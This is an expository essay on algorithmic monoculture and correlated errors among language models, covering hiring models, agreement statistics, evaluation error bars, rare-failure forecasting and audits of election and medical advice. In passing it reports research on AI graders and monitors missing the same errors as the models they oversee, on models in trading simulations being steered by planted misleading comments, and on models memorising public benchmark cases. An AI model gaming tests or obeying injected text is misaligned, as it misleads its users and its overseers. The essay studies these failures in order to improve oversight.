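In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), Hedden and Raghavan argue that monoculture is less harmful than most of this literature suggests. Raghavan also co-authored the two-firm model. They mainly dispute the claim that a shared algorithm shuts more people out of work. They reason that once the top candidate takes a job, the runner-up is first in line at the next firm. With 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people remain jobless however the firms choose. They allow one exception, congestion, in which searches fail because firms pursue the same candidates. Baek, Bastani and Chen study this problem in *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025).

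Whether one algorithm or 90 would be more likely to shut out a whole social group depends on the biases that the algorithms actually have. A single algorithm might seem riskier, because 90 algorithms would all have to share a bias to exclude the group. Hedden and Raghavan reply that people can lose out without being at the bottom of anyone's list. For example, someone gets no job if every firm ranks them second, each behind a different favourite.

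Separate algorithms can also exclude the same person year after year. If one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and the other ranks them C, B, A, the firms hire A and C, and B gets no job. B is still left out if both firms reverse their rankings the next year. If the firms shared one ranking, reversing it would leave a different person without a job.

The pymetrics results are compatible with this argument because they measure rejections at screening, while Hedden and Raghavan count jobs. Kathleen Creel, a co-author of both studies of rejection, argues elsewhere that an applicant has a real chance only if a human considers the application. Hedden and Raghavan answer that a sports team that misses the playoffs still had a chance when the season began. They see little benefit in reaching a recruiter if it doesn't change who gets the job. But a fixed number of jobs determines only how many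 people lose out, not how long a particular person has to search. Someone who has to send 25 applications instead of 10 is worse off even if they eventually find work.

A different objection concerns how many routes to success a society offers. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) borrows a thought experiment about a society in which being a warrior is the only desirable role and one test at sixteen decides who becomes one. Even if every child had the same upbringing and the test were fair, a child with other talents would have no way to succeed. The paper follows the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin in calling such a test a bottleneck. Its severity depends on how many people and opportunities it affects, and on how strictly it bars those who fail. The paper uses "algorithmic pluralism" for the opposite situation, in which algorithms, alone or together, leave people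 many different routes to success.

Hedden and Raghavan reply to arguments of this kind that a shared algorithm can reward many sorts of merit, and that having many routes often favours people with the money and time to try them all. In Peng and Garg's model, for instance, sending extra applications helps much more under polyculture. Although a shared algorithm can reward many sorts of merit, a vendor may have no reason to build one that does.

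Hedden and Raghavan give more weight to the loss of information in the two-firm and many-firm models, but they have three answers to it. First, real polycultures are less diverse than the models assume, because separate evaluators also share errors, such as hiring managers' general tendency to overrate attractive candidates. Second, the loss stays limited when firms can choose, because those that would gain from new information have a reason to look for it. Third, a single algorithm can combine the judgments of many evaluators. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, a shared algorithm that averaged all the firms' estimates made the best hires, separate estimates came close behind, and a single shared estimate did worst. They concede that combining judgments this way may be impractical, because someone would first have to collect every hiring manager's opinion.

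Hedden and Raghavan consider a lack of exploration perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture. Suppose people choose one after another between two options, and each takes the one with the better record so far. If the better option happens to do badly early on, people stop choosing it and its record never recovers. In a monoculture everyone sees the same record. If several groups keep separate records, some of them may stay with the better option and produce the evidence in its favour. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, a monoculture fails to identify the better option more often than groups with separate records do. The problem shrinks if the platform experiments deliberately, if people's tastes differ, or if some people ignore the recommendations. Hiring also forces some exploration, because only one firm can hire the top candidate.

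### From hiring to advice

In hiring, many decision-makers judge the same applicant, whereas a single advice model serves many people who make decisions about their own lives. Most of what these people choose is not scarce, so two patients can both take the right medicine.

The two-firm paradox disappears without scarcity. Suppose we replace Ana, Ben and Carl with three treatments worth 200, 100 and 0 to a patient, and two patients can choose the same one. Each patient gets 150 on average with private advisers as accurate as the recruiters, and 153 with the shared algorithm. The more accurate adviser is better on average, however strongly the errors correlate. The paradox can return when users want the same flat, specialist appointment or university place. In those cases, the guarantee that at least half the value is kept does not cover a shared error, because if the model always ranks two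 options the wrong way round, δ is 1 and there is no bound.

The best defence of monoculture also depends on scarcity. When the number of jobs is fixed, so is the number of people without one, but the number of people who receive bad medical advice can vary. When a model wrongly tells someone to stop taking a medicine, nobody else becomes healthy in their place. Hedden and Raghavan recognise this limit, noting that every film jury could give its best-actor award to the same person, so identical judgments there would exclude more people. They leave medicine to future work.

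Peng and Garg's argument for polyculture is also weaker for advice than for hiring. A strong applicant needs only one firm to judge correctly, but a patient with a bad adviser gains nothing from other people's good advisers unless those people share what they were told. Using separate advisers therefore does not necessarily lower the average number of people misled, though it does make it more likely that someone nearby has a better answer.

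Outcome homogenization can be measured for a single model if question types take the place of employers in the formula, since the 2022 tests already combined different tasks for the same person. Without this change, the measure always equals 1, because there is only one decision-maker and one decision. Suppose a model is wrong for 10% of users on each of three question types. If the errors were independent, it would be wrong on all three for one user in 1,000. If it is actually wrong on all three for 20 in 1,000, homogenization is 20, and those users may have something in common, such as a language that the model handles badly. This measure complements the error correlation between users, which compares different people's answers.

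The idea of a bottleneck applies in part to advice models. A popular model affects many people and decisions, but it doesn't strictly bar anyone from anything, because users can ignore it. Still, 75% of participants in the UK trial described earlier reported following the advice, so a popular model may steer most of its users toward the same choices.

The exploration result applies best to AI advice, because it already assumes that everyone can pick any option. Hedden and Raghavan call it a strong reason to favour polyculture in such settings. If a chatbot recommends the same exercises to everyone with back pain, few people will try the alternatives, and evidence that one of them works better may never appear. Learning would be slower than in the theorem, because a chatbot rarely gets feedback on how its advice turned out and would have to rely on later studies and reviews. The quarter of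 people who don't follow the advice would provide some of the missing exploration.

People's choices can become more alike without becoming worse. In an experiment reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), talking to an AI model made people's choices more similar and reduced their errors on tasks with an objective answer. Choices converged even when the model was sycophantic, though such a model tends to tell people with different views different things. One possible reason is that people expect flattery and correct for it. Consistent with this, less frequent AI users converged less.

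Combining several advisers and training a model to withstand monoculture, the subject of *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), also work without scarcity. But a second model helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first model's.

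## Whether a second model makes independent mistakes

Someone who doubts a chatbot's answer can ask another company's chatbot the same question. Agreement between the two models is strong evidence that the answer is right if their mistakes are unrelated, but much weaker evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes. In that case, a population that divides its questions among several companies' models is also only a little safer than one that relies on a single model.

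### Measuring the overlap

Counting how often two models agree is not enough, because accurate models agree mostly by being right. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions even if their errors are unrelated. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore compare the observed agreement with the level that chance would produce:

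chance-adjusted score = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would, and a score of 1 means they always agree.

Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 four-option questions, and each gets 800 right. Both are right on 720 and both are wrong on 120. On 90 of those 120, they choose the same wrong option. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 640 questions and wrong on 40, and they would choose the same wrong option on about 13.

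| What counts as agreement | Observed | Expected by chance | Chance-adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right or both wrong | 84% | 68% | 0.50 |
| Same answer | 81% | 65% | 0.45 |
| Same wrong answer, when both are wrong | 75% | 33% | 0.63 |

The first row uses an older measure called error consistency, which equals the error correlation ρ when two models have the same error rate. However, it counts two different wrong answers as agreement. The second row corrects this with a simple version of CAPA, the measure that Goel and colleagues propose. The full version also uses the probability that each model gives to each option, so two models that narrowly prefer different options don't count as complete opposites.

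Users need to know how far to trust an answer that both models give. In the example, the models agree on 810 questions and are wrong on 90 of them, or 11%. A single model is wrong 20% of the time, so agreement between the two cuts the risk of error by a little under half. If their errors were independent, only 2% of the shared answers would be wrong.

### Hundreds of models on the same questions

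The largest study of this kind, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), used existing multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards. On Helm, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, 349 models had answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options, and the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

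Models from the same company shared more of their wrong answers, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. More accurate models also shared more of their wrong answers. In the Helm regression, two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree on their errors about 13 points more often than two average models, even if they come from different companies. Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models when they compared only models of similar accuracy from different developers.

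A different company name doesn't guarantee a different model. When a model from Google and one from the company Writer both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

Overlap also distorts tests, because developers often use one model to grade another. A grader that makes the same mistake as the model it grades will mark the wrong answer as right. In the Helm data, graders overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. In an example from Goel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B graded a smaller Qwen model as right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B as right 67%. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, which have an answer key, the small Qwen model scored 41% and Llama 51%. A model that monitors another model's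 conversations can also miss the same kinds of mistakes that the other model does.

Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with real résumés. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had decided independently, only 0.3% would have got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable. In a second simulation, where firms competed for the same people, firms made the best hires when they used the latest models from different companies. Those models shared more errors than a random selection, but their greater accuracy mattered more.

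In *Monoculture or Multiplicity* (2025), Gorecki and Hardt tested the opposite worry, that models with about equal accuracy disagree about individual people, so a person's fate depends on which model a bank or employer uses. They compared 50 models on six prediction tasks, using four versions of the prompt, and the results fell between the two extremes. The models resembled each other, but they rarely all rejected the same person. Changing the prompt also changed some of a single model's predictions, so users who word a question differently may not all get the same mistake.

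### Hard questions and wrong answer keys

The chance levels so far assume that all questions are equally hard. Like the independently written programs, models can fail together on hard questions without having anything else in common. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed data from both leaderboards with a statistical model that gives each question its own difficulty. Most of the excess agreement on Helm disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. Nikhil Garg also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues.

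Models' errors may still be correlated even if they look independent after adjusting for question difficulty, because the difficulty estimates come from the models' own answers. If every model has the same blind spot, the analysis treats the affected questions as hard and finds no remaining correlation. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this with programs that predict people's incomes. When they analysed 40 programs of the same kind, the errors seemed unrelated until they added programs of other kinds for comparison. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can account for any amount of overlap, and they advise researchers to justify their choice of baseline and report results for several.

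For someone seeking a second opinion, how often both models fail on the same questions matters more than why. If both fail because a question is hard, the second model still gives no warning. The cause does matter when deciding what to do instead, because it is worth asking a human expert if the question is hard only for language models, but the expert will fail too if it is hard for everyone.

Some apparent shared errors come from flaws in the test. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined a test of more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that all 37 models got wrong. In some cases where the models agreed on an answer, the question was flawed. Anyone measuring overlap should therefore check the answer key for the questions that every model fails.

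### What a second opinion is worth

Three studies from 2026 report error correlations (ρ) that we can put into the earlier formula for the effective number of advisers, which gives 2/(1 + ρ) for two models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* tested small models on rough numerical estimates. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested models as judges. Frontier models are the most capable models available, and open-weight models are those anyone can download and run.

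| Task | Models compared | Error correlation | Two answers are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical estimates | The same small model, asked twice | 0.91 | 1.05 independent ones |
| Numerical estimates | Two different small models | 0.59 | 1.26 |
| Judging | Frontier models from different companies | 0.42 | 1.41 |
| Judging | Average pair from a panel of nine | 0.39 | 1.44 |
| Judging | A frontier model and an open-weight model | 0.07 | 1.87 |

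Asking a different model is clearly better than asking the same one again, but in every row except the last, the second model adds less than half of what an independent adviser would. The last row is misleading because the formula assumes the advisers are equally accurate, but the frontier judges were more accurate than the open-weight ones. A weak model can disagree with a strong one just because it makes more mistakes.

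The chance that both models are wrong depends on their error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ as well as on ρ:

chance that both are wrong = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

Suppose the first model is wrong on 5% of questions. If a second model has the same error rate and an error correlation of 0.4 with the first, both models will be wrong on 2.2% of questions. A second model with a correlation of 0.2 but an error rate of 20% would raise that to 2.7%, so it is the worse choice even though its errors are less correlated with the first model's.

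*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) found that choosing a second model from a different family can do little to reduce shared errors. The study had 15 open-weight models judge whether claims were true, and read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another method of reading the verdicts. That share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so it is better to measure a particular pair than to infer its shared errors from which companies made the models.

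The same study describes a way to find some shared errors without an answer key. Researchers give both models a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. In the models' written answers, this check caught between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes. It can't catch an error when both models accept a false claim and reject its opposite, which is the more dangerous case for advice.

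Adding more models doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because they can make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority answer was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. A user who saw all 15 answers would often have the right one but no way to tell which it was.

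All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), a study of 67 models, points out that the rate at which all models are wrong limits every method of choosing among their answers. On open-ended questions in mathematics, coding and science, estimates of this rate based on the correlation between pairs of models were too low by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3. When the same science questions came with multiple-choice options, at least one model was nearly always right. Most people who ask for advice don't supply a list of options, so the open-ended results are probably the better guide.

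### Similar answers where nothing is simply right or wrong

Overlap is harder to measure when a question has no single correct answer, as is the case for much advice. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 of 26,000 open-ended requests collected from real chatbot conversations, with 50 answers per model to each request. Software scored how similar two answers were in meaning. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. For answers to the same request, the average similarity within one model exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases, and the averages for pairs of different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

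That comparison makes the similarity look more striking than it is, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and some vocabulary. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and 20% to 32% of these pairs also scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so part of the effect remains. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river, but the rest contained dozens of other ideas. Asking for variety in the prompt also helped.

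The original study had no human answers for comparison. *The One-Word Census* (2026) did, though for a much simpler task. It asked 105 models for one-word answers in various categories, and their answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of 20. In one category, 95% of all the answers were "oak".

Different models can also lean the same way on questions with serious consequences. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) studied patients who used a chatbot for health advice. The chatbot was cautious about medicines and tended to encourage diagnostic tests, and the researchers found the same pattern when they tried other models. Each answer might be defensible for the individual patient, but across a population the result could be too many scans and too few people taking medicines they need. Patients who consulted a second chatbot would probably get the same advice.

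### Forecasting errors that share an outcome

For forecasts, the strongest evidence of overlap looks like the average correlation of 0.77 that Spiro found between the errors of different models. In the first study, Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The error was the forecast minus the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. The errors of GPT-4o and Claude correlated at 0.82, and the other two pairs at about 0.75. Because the models might have learned some outcomes in training, Spiro repeated the analysis without the 154 questions that all three had answered correctly with near certainty, and the average barely changed.

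But the way the study calculates errors produces a high correlation by itself. Both models' errors subtract the same outcome, so they move together even if the forecasts are unrelated. For two forecasters whose forecasts have nothing to do with each other or with the outcome, and vary equally,

error correlation = variance of outcomes/(variance of outcomes + variance of forecasts)

Suppose half the questions turn out yes, and two forecasters independently choose every probability at random between 0 and 1. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and each forecaster's probabilities have a variance of 0.083, so the two forecasters' errors correlate at 0.75. Three such forecasters would be worth 1.2 independent ones, the same as the three models.

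Good forecasters' errors can also be highly correlated. If two people both give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads, their errors are identical on every toss, although neither has made a mistake. The correlation of 0.77 does show that averaging the three models' forecasts would reduce their total error very little, but it is much weaker evidence that the models share flaws. Comparing it with the 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters is fair only if the human figures come from the same formula and similar questions.

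A better test would calculate the correlation separately for questions that turned out yes and questions that turned out no. The outcome would be constant within each group, so the random forecasters would score 0. Even this test wouldn't isolate mistakes, since well-informed forecasters also agree for good reasons.

### When agreement helps and when it harms

Ross and colleagues dealt with a similar problem when they gave seven models 64 trading scenarios. The scenarios varied in the gap between an asset's price and its true value, the recent price trend, the volatility and analysts' views. For each model, they estimated how strongly its trades responded to the gap, subtracted that response, and compared what was left.

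The remaining behaviour correlated more strongly between more capable models, but whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. The 21 pairs are weaker evidence than 21 independent pairs would be, because each of the seven models appears in six of them. The remaining behaviour can also include sensible reactions to a price trend, so it is not all error.

As with the effective number of advisers, adding models reduces this remaining variation only up to a point. If the variation has variance σ² in each model and an average correlation of ρ between models, the variance of the models' average never falls below ρσ². Ross and colleagues measured a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of 0.010 for any number of models. This implies a ρ of about 0.48, so averaging even an unlimited number of such models would reduce the variance only about as much as averaging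 two independent ones.

In the market simulations, this agreement was useful as long as the information was accurate. The asset's true value began at 100, jumped to 120 and later fell to 90, while copies of one model traded alongside random traders. The differences between models came mainly from how aggressively they traded when the price was wrong. In markets without random traders, the average pricing error was about 1.3 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and 2.1 with the more cautious Claude Sonnet 4.6.

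In another version, every model received eight comments each round claiming that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high and telling it to trade on a lower figure. Every trade had pushed the price toward the true value when the comments were neutral, but with the misleading comments only 68% of Gemini's trades did, compared with 54% of Claude Haiku 4.5's and 42% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Sonnet did worse than chance even though it had the highest general capability scores of the three.

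Each market contained only one kind of model, so the simulations don't show whether a mixture would have done better. Ross and colleagues argue mathematically that mixing model families removes only the errors specific to one family, not those that come from shared information. Advice models could have this problem when they search the web, because two chatbots from different companies may find the same false article.

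All of this evidence comes from a simplified market with a single asset, whose true value the researchers set themselves. Real markets have many connected assets and traders who adapt, which could make the effects stronger or weaker. Ross and colleagues leave open whether models behave the same way outside finance.

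## What test questions can show, before and after release

Researchers could measure the overlap between models because they had questions with known answers. Companies use the same kind of test to look for errors in a single model before release, and outsiders use it afterwards. How much a good result proves depends on how many questions there are and how closely related they are.

### What a clean test rules out

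If a model fails with probability *p* on each trial, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For small *p*, this falls to 5% when *np* is about 3, so

95% upper limit on the failure rate after a clean test ≈ 3/*n*

After 10,000 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, or 300,000 bad answers in a billion. All of them could be the same wrong answer to one type of question. Lowering that limit to 1,000 bad answers in a billion would take three million clean trials. One failure in *n* trials raises the limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*.

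The usual error bars, which rely on the central limit theorem, have zero width when a test has no failures. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against them for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. One test it discusses has 20 questions, and a perfect score on 20 questions still leaves an upper limit of 14% on the failure rate.

The limit on the error rate also applies only to the mix of questions in the test. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that 0.51% of US conversations with Claude were specifically about elections or voting. A random sample of 10,000 such conversations would contain about 51 on that subject. If Claude handled all 10,000 correctly, the limit would be 0.03% for the whole mix but about 6% for elections and voting.

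### Why related questions count for less

Ten rewordings of one question tell a tester less than ten unrelated questions, because the model tends to get them all right or all wrong. For *n* answers in equal groups of *m*, with an error correlation of ρ within each group,

effective number of trials = *n*/[1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

The formula for the effective number of advisers applies to each group of repeated trials. If the 10,000 trials are 100 questions asked 100 times each and ρ is 0.5, they are equivalent to about 198 independent trials. The upper limit on the rate of bad answers then rises from 0.03% to 1.5%, or from 300,000 bad answers in a billion to 15 million.

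When a test finds no failures, this correction is only approximate, and testers cannot estimate ρ from the results. A cautious tester would count each question once, however often the model answers it, which gives a limit of 3% for 100 questions.

When there are failures, the tester can multiply the ordinary standard error by √[1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]. If the groups differ in size, the tester can instead redraw whole groups at random thousands of times and record how much the score varies. Kelly and colleagues did this with their families of four similar questions. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for such calculations, cites Miller's finding in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) that corrected standard errors can be more than three times the ordinary ones. A test whose standard error is three times as large is only as precise as a test with a ninth as many independent questions.

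### Measuring the error correlation

To estimate ρ, a tester asks each question several times and separates the variation between questions from the variation within them. In this invented test, a model answers 20 questions ten times each:

| Wrong answers out of ten | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| One | 2 |
| Eight | 1 |
| Ten | 1 |

The model gives 20 wrong answers out of 200, an error rate of 10%.

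- Within questions: multiply each question's share of wrong answers by its share of right ones, and average the results over all 20 questions. Multiplying by 10/9 to correct for the small number of tries gives 0.019.
- Between questions: the 20 error rates have a variance of 0.077. About 0.002 of this is chance variation (the within-question part divided by ten), which leaves 0.075.

ρ = between/(between + within) = 0.075/(0.075 + 0.019) = 0.80

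Statisticians call this quantity the intraclass correlation. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) recommends publishing it alongside accuracy. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured values from 0.59 to 0.95 on programming questions, so the invented 0.80 is not extreme.

The estimate depends almost entirely on the two worst questions. Without them it would be zero, so a tester who happened to leave them out would conclude that the errors were independent. The remedy is to ask more questions, with fewer tries each. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) gives a formula for how much of the variation in average scores reflects real differences rather than chance. At ρ = 0.80, that share is 98% with ten tries and still 92% with three. With about 200 answers to collect, it would therefore be better to ask 67 questions three times each than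 20 questions ten times each.

Repeating a question in the same words from the same account shows only what happens when people ask in the same way. Real users word their questions differently, and a chatbot may have information about them. A tester should therefore vary the wording and the account, and calculate ρ separately for pairs of answers to the same wording and pairs to different wordings. If ρ is 0.8 for the same wording and 0.3 for different wordings, many users will avoid the error just by asking in their own words.

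The account used for testing also matters, because answers can vary by user. For *AI and Elections*, its report on election questions, the US democracy group States United tested Google's AI both in a private browsing session and through an account with a history of election-sceptic browsing. MIT researchers are comparing the election answers that different users receive, but they consider it too early for firm conclusions about bias or accuracy, according to Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*.

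Grading can also distort the estimate. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two AI judges repeatedly scored the same answers to 29 questions, and 45% of the variation in scores came from their own inconsistency. Random grading mistakes make errors look more independent than they are. If a judge always marks the same right answer as wrong, it adds a shared error that the tested model doesn't have.

### Fixed errors on easy questions

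The five best models in *Humanity's First Exam* would get all sixteen answers right for only 86% of families. On average across the 18 models tested, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model failed on all six tries, and the rest came from questions it sometimes got right.

The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, is close to the fixed-error model in the earlier example. At its highest reasoning setting, it was wrong on 2.2% of single tries, and it would get 2.1% of the questions wrong four times in a row. So ρ is above 0.9 for people who ask exactly the same question.

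With less reasoning, the same model was wrong on 5.1% of tries, but the share of questions it would fail four times in a row was still 2.1%. The extra reasoning removed scattered errors and left the shared ones, so accuracy improved while ρ rose. This is not a general rule, since more reasoning reduced both kinds of error in OpenAI's smaller GPT-6.2 Sol.

Similar questions failed together much less often. In the top twelve models, the correlation between failures within a family of four questions was only 0.09 to 0.20, and most families with a failure had just one troublesome question. Questions in a family differ in details such as names, word order or the layout of a picture, and can have different right answers. For these puzzles, a question type can be very narrow, so a tester who tries one version of a question learns little about the next. The sycophancy of April 2025, by contrast,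 affected conversations on unrelated subjects.

Even a narrow error can affect several models. In one family of four questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, although nearly all their answers to the other three were right.

### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

A test that records only whether each answer was right or wrong can miss rare failures, because a question that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one on the thousandth try. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability that each test question produces a specified bad answer. They then used the highest probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set of questions.

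The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extreme events such as record floods. Jones and colleagues convert each question's probability *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of questions above a given score should fall linearly as that score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

As a simplified example with two points instead of ten, suppose the riskiest question in a hundred produces the bad answer once in 10,000 tries (10⁻⁴), and the riskiest in a thousand does so once in 1,000 (10⁻³). The exponent has shrunk to three quarters of its size, and the straight line implies that it shrinks by the same factor each time the number of questions grows tenfold.

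| Number of questions | Riskiest question gives the bad answer |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | Once in 10,000 tries |
| 1,000 (measured) | Once in 1,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | Once in about 180 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | Once in about 50 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | Once in about 18 |

To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated up to 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the results for 10,000 to 90,000. Most of the forecasts were based on the probabilities that the models assigned to one particular harmful text. The forecast for the riskiest request was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some forecasts missed by much more, so the average error was a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted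 a bell curve to all the scores.

A smaller trial sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword, which is closer to how one would test advice. The average error was only a factor of about 1.5, but the trial required at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 requests.

Newer methods need fewer samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, where bad answers are common, and then adjusts for how much less likely the original model is to give them. It can estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would contain no failure 95% of the time. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) doesn't need a second version of the model. Its method pauses the model at intervals while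 it is writing and gives more of the samples to unfinished answers that seem to be heading toward a failure.

The forecasts assume that test questions and later questions come from the same mix, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the mix changes. Their largest deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests, so a forecast for a billion questions would go well beyond what they checked. Forecasting also requires someone to specify the bad answer in advance.

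Shared errors are also difficult to predict this way because the method extrapolates from intermediate probabilities. GPT-6.2 Astra would answer 97.5% of the exam's questions correctly four times in a row and 2.1% incorrectly four times in a row, leaving only 0.4% with mixed results. If a model is always right on most types of question and always wrong on a few, the probabilities for the questions it gets right may not indicate that it will fail on the others. The method is therefore better suited to occasional lapses, such as a refusal that sometimes fails, than to a fixed mistaken belief about a medicine.

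### Asking every new version the same questions

After release, outsiders can ask each new version the same panel of questions. Suppose an old version gets 50 of 1,000 questions wrong and a new one gets 70 wrong. If each had answered a different set of 1,000 questions, chance would produce a gap this large about 6% of the time. If both answered the same panel, and the new version got 30 questions wrong that the old one got right and fixed 10 of the old one's errors, chance would produce such a gap 0.2% of the time. Outsiders can also see which 30 errors are new. That would be worth knowing even if the new version had fixed 30 old errors and its score had stayed the same.

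Companies make many updates without announcing them (*LLM Spirals of Delusion*, 2026), so auditors can't always wait for a new version number before testing. One solution is to test continuously. An MIT team, for example, put 12,000 election questions to a dozen models almost daily from July 2024 until the US presidential election that November, and collected more than 16 million answers (Fortune, 2025).

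A fixed panel loses value if companies train on it or correct their models' answers only to the questions it contains. Kelly and colleagues therefore published 112 of their 544 questions and kept the rest private. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) checked whether such a split would reveal cheating on their medical test, NOHARM. They had two models memorise the public cases. Both then scored almost perfectly on those cases but not on the private ones, and none of the other models they tested showed this pattern.

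NOHARM is based on 100 real consultations in which doctors wrote to specialists for advice, plus 1,000 variants with changed details. Twenty-nine physicians rated how helpful or harmful 4,249 possible actions would be. Following a model's recommendations could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 37% if the doctor had done nothing. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to mention a necessary test. A check that looks only for false statements would miss these omissions, and patients are unlikely to report them.

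Every model did worse when details changed in ways that should not have affected the advice. This suggests that some errors depend on how a doctor describes the case, so they would not affect everyone with the same illness. If the correlation ρ within a case is 0.5, the 1,100 tasks provide about as much information as 183 independent ones, and Wu and colleagues are right to resample whole cases when they calculate error bars. Doctors wrote the cases, so patients' own questions may produce other errors.

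### Voting and news

The NPR report *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) describes a test of seven AI services before the US midterm elections of November 2026. Page Gardner's nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, commissioned the test, which covered ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features in Google Search. The researchers took common questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, according to *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026). The questions covered every candidate in 63 close races, and the researchers had 151,872 answers by late October.

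In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. On these questions, Claude was wrong or outdated about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Gardner concludes that which service people used mattered more than which question they asked. This would make a second opinion useful, but the averages don't show how often two services made the same mistake. The 151,872 answers also amount to fewer independent trials than that, because the same questions recur across races and services.

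Error rates in other tests are quite different. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the company Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections. The two tests used different questions and definitions of an error, so an audit is more useful for comparing versions or services within the same panel than for estimating a general error rate.

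Comparisons over time can be hard to interpret even when the method stays the same. In June and July 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries checked more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave about the news. The European Broadcasting Union's summary, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, reports that almost half the answers had at least one significant problem and a fifth had major inaccuracies. The German broadcaster DW notes that an earlier BBC study with the same method had found significant problems in more than half. But that study involved only the BBC, so some of the difference may come from adding other countries and languages.

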